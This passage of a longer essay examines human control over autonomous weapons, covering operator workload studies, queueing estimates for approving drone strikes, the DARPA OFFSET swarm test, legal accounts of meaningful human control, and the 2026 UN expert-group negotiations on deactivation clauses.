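People work best at a moderate workload, according to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000), a review written for the US Air Force. When pilots have too much to do, they fix on a few obvious cues and miss others. In 1972 the crew of an airliner over Florida was so preoccupied with a burned-out indicator light that they did not notice the aircraft slowly descending, and it crashed in the Everglades. Pilots with too little to do get bored and monitor less well.

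Watching for rare events is tiring because people have to keep paying attention while almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made an occasional double jump. They began missing more of these jumps within about half an hour. An operator who supervises a weapon under control by exception has much the same job, with longer gaps between events.

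Automation therefore doesn't necessarily free the operator. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested whether keeping the decision to fire burdens the operator more than giving it up. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had to follow a set path, correct warning lights and gauges, and deal with ground targets that appeared about once a minute. In one six-minute trial, the computer found and identified each target and fired. In another, it found and identified the targets but left firing to the pilot.

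When the pilots kept the decision to fire, they corrected the lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds instead of 3.81. They followed the flight path slightly less closely and rated their workload about the same. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control over the release of weapons.

This is good evidence against the idea that every act of control makes a person worse at everything else. But the experiment was small and short, and its targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, which are much easier to tell apart than a farmer and a fighter. The pilots also had to watch the fully automatic system, because they knew Hancock would ask how many targets it had destroyed correctly. So the experiment compared deciding with watching, not with being free to do something else, as the crew of an AI Molniya is once the drone has left. That crew does save attention, but it gives up the ability to stop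 the drone, veto its attack or see its status.

Automation can also shift work to the times when people are busiest. Olson describes how cockpit computers reduced pilots' workload during cruise, when it was already low, and increased it near airports, where crews had to reprogram the computer after each change of route. A weapon with a map boundary and a target list could cause the same problem. Setting it up before a patrol may be easy, but a unit retreating under fire would have to redraw the boundary as it moved.

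### One operator, several weapons

Suppose one operator must approve every attack by a group of armed drones. On average, each drone requests approval every two minutes and each answer takes 15 seconds. Eight drones would then fill all of the operator's time, since 120 / 15 = 8.

Requests start to queue well before that because they bunch together. If requests arrive at random and the time needed to answer them also varies at random, the mean wait before the operator turns to a request is 15 × ρ / (1 − ρ) seconds, where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy.

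| Drones | Operator busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait more than a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 5 s | 1% |
| 4 | 50% | 15 s | 7% |
| 6 | 75% | 45 s | 28% |
| 7 | 88% | 105 s | 53% |
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

Going from four drones to seven multiplies the wait for the operator by seven, to 105 seconds. A truck at 50 km/h travels about 1.5 km in that time, so under control by consent, the drone may lose it. Under control by exception with a one-minute veto period, the seven drones would carry out more than half of their attacks before the operator had looked at them, if the operator took the requests in order.

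In the formula, a drone can make new requests while an old one is still waiting. If each drone circles until it gets an answer, then makes its next request two minutes later on average, the mean wait with seven drones is only about 17 seconds. But the operator then answers about 166 requests an hour instead of 210.

If software can settle four in five requests without a person, one operator can handle up to forty drones instead of eight. That increase, which no operator could match by reacting faster, is the main attraction of giving the weapon more freedom.

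Operators can control fewer drones than an older model predicts because they don't always notice when a drone needs them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* added the drones' waiting time to that model, and the predicted number fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. It fell by 36% even under control by exception, where drones rarely have to queue for an answer. A status display that shows which drone needs attention can therefore reduce the workload, even though it is one more thing to look at.

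### Simulated drones

In early experiments, having to approve each action seemed to help operators more than it burdened them. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) describes tests in which people searched for targets with simulated drones under manual control, consent or exception. Under consent, the automation acts only if the operator approves; under exception, it acts unless the operator objects. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), which reviews this research, reports that consent gave the best performance, the best awareness of the situation and the most trust with up to four drones.

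Four drones may be few enough for one person to control. Cummings and colleagues also describe experiments in which operators had to consent to each action, and their performance fell sharply as the workload rose. In others, management by exception, where the drones act unless the operator vetoes, helped operators schedule the work of several drones. But in one experiment by the same research group, with four highly autonomous drones, management by exception produced the best results on several measures, yet soldiers would not accept it as an improvement because drones also destroyed friendly targets more often.

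An overloaded operator can also clear the queue by approving requests without checking them. In a study covered by the review, Dunlap and colleagues tested a system in which combat drones proposed plans to an operator. The proposals were usually right, so operators got into the habit of accepting them. With more automation, the drones attacked more things that were not targets. The researchers tried four, six and eight drones and limited their final design to four.

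The review gives estimates of how many machines one person can handle: five combat drones that attack air defences, eight loitering munitions that search a wide area, or twelve cruise missiles. The cruise missiles flew and navigated by themselves, so the operator only had to manage their missions. The figure for loitering munitions is for ones that could detect targets and divide up the work among themselves, which no fielded munition could do at the time.

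The number of machines alone is a poor guide to workload. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, cite an experiment that found no significant difference between two drones and four except in combination with other factors. In the queue example too, workload depends on how often each drone needs an answer and how long that answer takes, so forty drones that rarely need help can be less work than seven that often do.

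### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest field test took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was part of OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small ground robots and drones as they searched buildings and dealt with mock enemies. On the main test days, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones. The commander did not steer the vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*, Adams compares the job to that of an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

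Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room, and software estimated workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, some of which used only simulated vehicles, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3%) exceeded the overload threshold.

Overload was more common in busy periods than that average suggests. On the day important visitors came, the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. After the visitors left, the figure was under 5%. The longest spell of overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. The longest in the whole exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, during a network failure that kept interfering with the commander's orders. If an ambush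 had begun during either spell, the commander would already have been overloaded.

The commanders' accounts point to the same causes. One recalled that position reports once lagged by at least half a minute, leaving the team "flying blind". Both disliked picking vehicles by hand when they couldn't rely on the software to do it. A commander once felt "red lined" while going through the launch area to start only simulated drones, because a mistake could have endangered the safety crew standing among the real ones. This job was one of the most demanding in the exercise and the closest it came to lethality control.

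#### How far the result carries over to weapons

The two commanders had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week. They worked inside a building, out of danger, while other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and handled much of the radio traffic. An average platoon would have none of these advantages.

The targets were also far easier to identify than real ones. They were printed markers that the robots' cameras could read reliably, so the commander never had to judge whether a person was a fighter. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Adams and colleagues expect even a few video feeds to add to the workload, but a soldier who has to approve attacks on people would need them.

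The team could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so for the visual part of the workload it used an average from a model of a different job. As a result, the measurements may also have missed moments when the commander had far too much to look at. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort.

The commanders' own ratings had different faults. During the visitors' tour, the commander was doing a great deal of work but rated workload as fairly low and stress at or near the top of the scale. On the day of the network failure, the one regular set of questions that would have coincided with a peak was not asked because of a distraction.

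OFFSET is strong evidence that one trained person can direct the movements of about a hundred robots, but it provides little evidence on whether that person could approve their shots. If a hundred armed robots each requested approval every two minutes, it would take 13 operators to keep up, and more to keep waits short.

### What people want when they are busy

Airline pilots have decades of experience with machines that can act without them. For *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 of them. The pilots strongly preferred automation that acts only with their consent, most often citing control as the reason. But when time pressure or workload was high, or the task was not critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts unless they object.

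Soldiers may be similar. Someone who asks for a say over every shot on a form after an exercise might gladly hand over some of those decisions in a firefight. This weakens the argument that control is a burden, because a weapon that lets its crew change modes could give them more control when they have time and less when they don't. However, decisions to fire are often both urgent and critical, which gives soldiers reasons both to hand them over and to keep them. Choosing the mode can also become a hazard, as it did with Patriot.

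The survey also gives reason to doubt that preferring consent leads to real control. About 78% of the pilots said automation had surprised them. Many thought it was too easy or too difficult to override, and some thought both.

Olson and Sarter (2001) then tested what consent achieves, in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the cockpit computer was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often failed to notice the problem and let the computer go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a mistake if the computer did more than they expected.

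A soldier could make the same mistake by approving an attack on one truck without realising that the weapon will go on to attack the rest of the convoy. The approval step still delays the unit and takes up its attention, but gives it little control. The display could reduce the danger by stating what the weapon will do after the first strike.

### The price of delegation

*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes a trade-off between the operator's workload, how unpredictable the machine is to the operator, and how competent the person and machine are together. At a given level of competence, an operator who does less of the work is less certain what the machine will do. Better design can reduce both workload and unpredictability, but there is still a trade-off between them.

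An armed robot on patrol is predictable if a soldier approves every burst, but approving them takes up most of the soldier's attention. If the robot picks its own targets anywhere in the valley, the soldier is free to do other things but cannot be sure what it will shoot. If it may fire only at armoured vehicles on one stretch of road, it is predictable and needs little attention, but it is useless against infantry in the trees. None of these arrangements satisfies soldiers who ask for control, low workload and a highly capable weapon.

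Miller (2014) concludes in *Delegation and transparency* that people usually cannot know everything an automated system is doing, and why, if it is to save them any effort. What a status display shows should therefore depend on what the person has delegated. A soldier who has told a drone to search a field needs to know when it has found something or cannot finish, but does not need to follow every turn.

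Miller's earlier paper, *Delegation Architectures*, lists five ways to give a machine instructions. For a loitering munition they might look like this:

| Type of instruction | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Destroy the radar |
| Plan | Follow the river, search the valley, then return |
| Something to avoid | Do not fly over the village |
| Something to include | Pass through this checkpoint and confirm position |
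| Priorities | Losing the target is better than risking a civilian |

A commander can combine them and give more detail where it matters. In Miller's prototype for combat drones, a user could plan an attack on an airfield by several aircraft with as few as five selections, and the software filled in the rest. Miller notes that the more authority users hand over, the more work they save.

The savings come with a delay between the instruction and its effects, which makes mistakes harder to catch. In Olson's example, a crew enters navigation data before take-off, and the data affects the flight only hours later, perhaps after relief pilots have taken over. Similarly, a night shift could inherit a search area that the day shift drew, without knowing that a friendly unit has since moved into it.

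Delegation also works less well when a mission doesn't go as planned. At Fort Campbell, one commander found the prepared mission plans fairly easy to run but had no real way to change them during a mission. When the robots found something new, the commander usually had to issue fresh orders, which brought back much of the work the plan had saved.

### Five ways to lighten the load

Units can reduce the burden without giving up human approval altogether. The table applies the queue formula to the seven drones that delayed each other by 105 seconds.

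| Change | New mean wait | What the unit gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put two targets in each request, which then takes 20 s to answer | 28 s | A third of the time spent on each target |
| Ask a person about only one case in five | 3 s | Human approval of the other four |
| Use familiar controls that cut each answer from 15 s to 12 s | 28 s | Possibly a better layout that crews would have to learn |
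| Add a second operator who shares the queue | 4 s | A soldier who could be doing something else |
| Use four drones instead of seven | 15 s | Three drones |

Grouping approval requests works well for targets that belong together, such as a column of tanks. It becomes dangerous when one target differs from the rest. An operator approving a group of ten vehicles may not notice that nine are trucks and one is a bus. Operators also need a quick way to remove the bus, if they notice it, without rejecting the trucks.

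Asking a human only about doubtful cases saves the most work, but the 3-second wait is optimistic because those are the hard cases. If they take 30 seconds each, the mean wait is 16 seconds and the ceiling is twenty drones instead of forty. The method also depends on the software correctly flagging doubtful cases. The robot in the earlier patrol example labelled the farmer hostile, so it would not have referred him to a human. Forty drones at the original rate would produce 1,200 cases an hour, of which software would settle 960 alone. If it got 1% of those wrong, it would make nearly ten mistakes an hour.

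Familiar controls that save three seconds per answer cut the wait by almost three-quarters, because small savings matter more when an operator is nearly overloaded. The joysticks and familiar map application that the surveyed soldiers asked for may therefore improve their control over the weapon more than another safety feature would. But controls mainly reduce the time it takes to give an answer, not the time it takes to judge a target. A familiar control can also mislead operators if its effect depends on the mode. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway.

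A second operator helps most if both can answer any request. If they divide the drones instead, four to one operator and three to the other, the mean waits are 15 and 9 seconds, still a large improvement. In the last shift at Fort Campbell, two commanders tried something similar, each taking half of the team's area. The one whose workload the team measured never reached overload and said the work became easier. The other said it became harder, because of the extra talk and because it was hard to tell which of them had caused events near the boundary.

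Adding people also defeats part of the purpose of buying autonomous weapons. Cummings and colleagues describe a military that wants one person to run many drones. Still, one extra soldier who cuts the wait from 105 seconds to 4 may be a better investment than an eighth drone, which would push a single operator past the limit.

Using fewer drones is the simplest remedy and needs no new technology. The unit's effectiveness falls by less than its number of drones, because a drone that spends its time waiting for an answer contributes little. The loss is greatest against a mass attack, when the unit may need every drone it has in the air at once. An operator with too few drones may also get bored, although one who flies two and spends a quarter of the time answering requests probably won't.

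### An enemy who doesn't ask

Some officials think an army that insists on human approval will lose to one that doesn't. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

The official may be right about adversaries, but whether they gain from it depends on how long approval takes relative to the rest of the attack. If a drone takes 20 minutes to reach its target, a 15-second approval adds about 1%, and the 105-second wait adds about 9%. A warship with ten seconds to stop a missile has no time for either. The Patriot batteries that needed the US Air Force's approval for each shot in 2003 had the same problem.

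Shooting faster also doesn't necessarily destroy more of the enemy. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate classifier, an operator's independent check raised the share of correct attacks from 50% to 90%. An army that attacks on every alarm would use 18 munitions to hit 9 real targets. An army that checks first would hit about 16 with the same 18 munitions, but it would need 36 alarms, and checking them at 15 seconds each would take one operator nine minutes. Checking works better if munitions are scarce, but attacking on every alarm may work better if targets escape quickly and drones are as cheap as the Molniya.

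The wasted shots may also hit the army that fired them. In the same Semafor report, a senior US special operations officer urges troops to make sure that AI strikes only where they intend. An enemy that doesn't care about civilians still has reason to protect its own soldiers, so it needs some way to keep its weapons from hitting them, even if that is only a line on a map.

Jamming is a stronger argument than speed for weapons that can attack without a person's approval. When a drone in Ukraine loses its link, a rule that requires approval prevents the attack instead of just delaying it. Of the five changes in the table, only requiring a person's decision in fewer cases helps with jamming, because the software can decide the rest without a link. If an attack still needs a person's decision, the crew can choose the target or set the drone's limits in advance, or keep the drone on the ground.

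## Meaningful human control as a legal and ethical standard

Soldiers want control over an autonomous weapon so that it does its job and doesn't kill them. Since 2013, diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued about a related demand called "meaningful human control". It means that people must understand a weapon well enough, and have enough time and power to control it, to be responsible for its attacks. The two demands overlap, but some versions of the standard don't require that anyone be able to switch the weapon off after launch, and most require that a crew with an off switch also know when to use it.

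### Four accounts of the standard

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 wanted human control over every individual attack, and later that year it set out three requirements:

- Information: operators and planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the attack, and why the system has suggested a particular object as a target.
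- Action: a person has to do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is acting without the information needed for meaningful human control. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes published a revised list of the elements of such control. It included the potential for timely intervention, which is the closest any of these early accounts comes to an emergency stop.

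Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from the way people use ordinary weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they proposed that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must also have tested the weapon, and the army must have trained its operators, well enough for them to control its use effectively. An operator can meet all these conditions at the moment of launch. Horowitz and Scharre were wary of a definition so strict that weapons in use for decades would fail it.

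Neither account explains why control makes someone responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. For a weapon, this becomes two conditions:

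- Tracking: the whole system, including the weapon and the people around it, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances, however many devices stand between those people and the effects.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does.

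A munition that homes in on warship radars over open sea might meet the tracking condition without an operator, because its commander has good reason to attack almost everything that matches its target profile. The same munition fails the condition in a port where the enemy has put a radar on a hospital roof, because it cannot detect that the hospital is a reason not to fire. An army could test for this by staging 100 situations that each contain a reason not to fire and counting how often the weapon and its crew together hold fire.

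The test would first require agreement on whose reasons count. A commander may see good reason to hit a bridge at noon, while people living beside it would see good reason to wait until midnight. The tracking condition refers to "relevant" moral reasons, but the theory doesn't specify them, so they have to come from law or ethics. Tracing is easier to apply. The tactical director in the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 had authority over the launchers, but if nobody had taught him what "ready" would do in automatic mode, the shootdown would trace back to whoever designed the training rather than to him.

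Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini wanted a standard that could vary with the weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they give human control three purposes. It should act as a fail-safe that keeps a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, ensure that a court can hold someone responsible, and leave decisions about people's lives, bodies and property to moral agents. They then adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

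| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Chooses the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Chooses a target | Must approve the attack (control by consent) |
| 4 | Chooses and attacks | Supervises and can override (control by exception) |
| 5 | Chooses and attacks | Nothing after activation |

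If-then rules match each kind of weapon, target and setting to a level of human control. Levels 1 and 2 apply by default, and anyone who wants less control needs international agreement to an exception. A likely exception is level 4 for a system that shoots down missiles to protect a ship.

This account is the most useful of the four for an engineer because it specifies which control a given weapon needs in a given place. It is also the hardest to reconcile with what soldiers want, because its default levels of control demand the most attention from the operator, and a unit that needs an exception would have to wait for governments to agree on one.

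### Judgment, command and habit

American officials prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording of Pentagon policy since 2012. A US working paper for UN talks in 2018 defends this choice on the grounds that an operator might control every function of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment, approving its suggested strikes by reflex. A commander might also exercise a great deal of judgment by choosing a weapon that steers itself accurately to the target, even though nobody controls it in flight.

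The point about reflexes is sound, as the experiments on automation bias suggest, but judgment without control is no better. An operator may correctly judge that the vehicle on the screen is a school bus, but that judgment has no effect if the operator cannot stop the attack. Liu and Xu note that the United States criticises "meaningful" as subjective and ambiguous, but "appropriate" is just as open to interpretation.

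Another objection is that control is the wrong relationship between people and machines. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Adam Hepworth and three colleagues argue that the standard assumes a simple machine and a person who manages its every move. They want armies to treat capable machines more like junior officers under "mission command", a tradition from the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of the operation, how much risk to accept and what the result should be, and subordinates work out how to achieve it.

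Mission command describes well what a commander does with forty drones, but it relies on trust between people. A lieutenant can understand why the colonel wants a bridge taken, refuse an unlawful order and go to prison for obeying one. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, marking several principles of mission command as applying to machines only in some respects. Under mission command, a commander who trusts a platoon to find its own route can also still call it back, and the surveyed soldiers wanted the same power over a machine.

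Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts are more concerned with what armies already do than with the choice of words. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they studied air-defence systems, which militaries have automated for decades. They found that operators need to understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choices, and that automation had gradually weakened all three abilities. Operators kept a formal role, but often a minimal one. Bode and Watts argue that by accepting this for years, states have quietly set a low standard for adequate human control.

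If Bode and Watts are right, a treaty that requires "human control" without defining it could endorse the practice its supporters oppose. The Patriot missile system is strong evidence that this can happen, since its crews worked for about twenty years under a rule of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. However, Bode and Watts studied missile defence, where people have only seconds to act. A drone that spends half an hour looking for supply trucks gives a person more time to take part, so armies that tolerate weak control over missile defence need not accept it everywhere.

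### Is a kill switch enough, and is it necessary?

A kill switch is not enough under any of these accounts. The crew also needs to know that something is wrong, have time to act and have a working link to the weapon. The captain of the Gettysburg could have stopped both launches against the American jets, but he thought the jets were missiles, so he lacked the information that Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre require.

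It's harder to say whether a kill switch is necessary. Finland's delegate told the UN expert group in September that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but armies don't usually consider artillery outside human control. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions would allow a weapon that can't be recalled.

The usual reply is that the gunner limits a shell's effects when firing it, because the shell will land close to a chosen point within a minute or so and will not search for other targets. In the earlier example, a civilian vehicle enters the search area every two hours on average. The chance that one arrives during a shell's 40-second flight is about 0.5%, compared with 15% during a loitering munition's 20-minute search. The munition might also select the vehicle as its target, whereas the shell would land near it only by chance.

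Limits set in advance can therefore provide some of the protection that a stop control does. Suppose an operator with a video link would notice and call off four in five attacks that become unlawful because a vehicle has arrived. The chance that a vehicle arrives during a 20-minute search and the operator misses it falls to about 3%. Other things being equal, a weapon without a link would carry the same risk if it searched for only four minutes. That might be too short to find a target, in which case the link is worth having despite its cost and weight.

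A kill switch is thus unnecessary for a weapon that resembles a shell, but it becomes more important the longer the weapon searches, the larger the area, and the more often civilians pass through. Finland's delegate added that onboard software can abort an attack after the crew has lost the ability to do so. This only helps with things the designers programmed the software to recognise, so it would not help with the hospital roof unless those things included hospitals.

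### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

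After that decision, a further clause requires attackers to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must do this, so lawyers generally apply it to the people who carry out an attack as well as those who ordered it. A pilot who sees children beside a depot has to break off the attack, even if the general who ordered it didn't know about them.

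The phrase "becomes apparent" causes the difficulty with autonomous weapons. If a weapon has no camera link, nothing becomes apparent to anyone, so on a narrow reading its crew can never break the rule. An army could then comply more easily by knowing less, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

Two other parts of the article count against that reading. The duty of constant care continues after launch. The duty to choose suitable means applies before launch, so a commander attacking a town where civilians come and go should need a good reason to use a munition without a video link when one with a link is available. Heavy jamming could be such a reason, but the commander would still have to make up for the missing link with a smaller area, a shorter search or a different target.

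At the expert group's final session, states disagreed about what human control should require. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, covers an afternoon spent largely on a few sentences about control. Ireland had proposed that people must remain able to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

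Norway's delegate replied that it meant something narrower. If the law requires a person to make a judgment at a certain moment, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon then. Norway cited Article 57 and objected to wording that could suggest a decision before activation is always enough. Pakistan's delegate distinguished between care, meaning how a commander behaves, and capacity, meaning the ability to act. A commander can be as careful as possible with a weapon that nobody can influence.

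Norway's version seems the better reading of the law, though it doesn't give soldiers a right to a stop button. It leaves open when the law requires a fresh judgment. The law practically never requires one for a shell, but it might require one for every attack by a drone that hunts vehicles in a town for an hour. Some of the states that matter most, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, have not joined Additional Protocol I. The ICRC regards the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as customary law, which binds them anyway, but that duty is only to do everything feasible.

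### American rules

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't ban any of them. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles.

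Several of its requirements match what the surveyed soldiers wanted. The weapon's interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and show them the system's status, as well as which actions are theirs and which are the system's. It must also provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or request the operator's input before continuing.

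A weapon without a radio link cannot get further input from its operator, so it can only end the attack. It could still satisfy the directive's wording on deactivation if its crew had clear procedures for switching it off on the ground, because the directive does not require a stop to work in flight or within a set time. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to these weapons, go further by calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate *deployed* systems that show unintended behaviour.

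A later administration can rewrite all of this, and the Trump administration is doing so. In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The new version had not appeared by late September, around when the deadline ran out, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, which relays a *Washington Post* investigation. The targeting doctrine revised in April mentions "completely autonomous systems", which suggests that the department wants room for less human involvement. It doesn't prove that the rules on status displays and deactivation will change, since both features are useful to an army however autonomous its weapons are.

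### From "meaningful" to "control and human judgment"

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Their expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

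The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Belgium's delegate reminded the group in September that many states had accepted this wording as a compromise. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event held alongside the talks that month with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

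In September the word order also changed, to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate had complained that the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. Britain's delegate argued that armed forces also use controls that aren't human, such as technical limits. Pakistan's delegate answered that if only the judgment is called human, a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself.

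#### The clause on deactivation

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS is the closest the talks came to what soldiers wanted. As one measure for keeping human control, it would have states ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The clause seems to cover emergency stops, kill switches and self-destruct devices, but because of "and/or", a weapon needs only one of them to comply. For example, a drone without an antenna would comply if a timer destroyed it after 40 minutes, even though no soldier could stop it before then.

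The draft also contains most of what soldiers might mean by lethality control. It lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. It would prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention and confine it to a defined perimeter and military objects. Interfaces have to be understandable, and states should do what they can to prevent automation bias. The draft does not specifically mention a display of system status.

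By September the clause on deactivation no longer listed self-destruct options and instead required that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in a timely manner. This was stricter, since a timer alone would arguably no longer meet the requirement. China's delegate pointed out that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose contact, and proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed".

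The US delegate objected to the word "timely" because the law of war sets no general time limit on a weapon's operation. The delegation instead proposed measures, where feasible, to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer served its military purpose. It took this wording from a CCW landmine protocol's standard for anti-vehicle mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, which requires a self-destruct or similar mechanism only to the extent feasible. The protocol is stricter about anti-personnel mines delivered the same way. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

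The American wording would not cover an emergency such as a weapon diving at a bus it has mistaken for an army truck, because the weapon would still be serving the purpose for which its crew switched it on. The delegation addressed this in a separate clause on measures "to the extent feasible" to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene. That clause is closer to the soldiers' override than anything in the December draft, but the word "feasible" would let an army omit these measures from a weapon that has no communications link.

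#### What survived

The group adopted its final report early on 5 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text retains a description of autonomous weapons, a statement that the law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. The adopted text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

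Human Rights Watch does not list the deactivation clause among the losses, which suggests that some version survived. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that, three days before the talks ended, its delegate Bonnie Docherty listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the points to keep. If the surviving version resembles the American proposal, it is a duty to switch the weapon off when its task is done, rather than to let anyone interrupt it. The chair had already dropped the limit on the number of attacks from his proposal that week, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for its return.

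Segye Ilbo reports that anonymous sources told the *Washington Post* about roughly 15 hours of late editing in a closed room, where the United States and Russia each had around ten legal experts and smaller delegations couldn't keep up. The sources said that a rule requiring human review of AI-selected targets before an attack had also been removed. The December draft has no rule with that exact wording. It does require a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and the sources may have meant that provision. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

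The newspaper also noted that some of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's own directive. A government may accept a rule at home, where it can waive or rewrite it, but reject the same rule in an international text that other states will interpret. But American soldiers would lose nothing if other countries had to follow the rules that American weapons are supposed to meet.

The final description of an autonomous weapon may matter more than the disputed clauses. Just before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the description depends on what a system can do, not what its designers built it for, so it covers a weapon that can attack by itself even if the weapon's main purpose is something else. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people behind the attack have picked out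 themselves, such as a particular formation. A category from which the weapon chooses its own targets is not a specific group in this sense, and a weapon that works this way falls under the description.

The chair's explanation partly answers the earlier question about the swarm and the scattered tanks, which US rules leave unclear. If the commander sent the swarm after that particular formation, people chose the target. If the swarm attacks any tank it finds once the formation has dispersed, the swarm is choosing targets from a category. The explanation doesn't settle how far the tanks can scatter before the first case becomes the second.

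### What the main parties want

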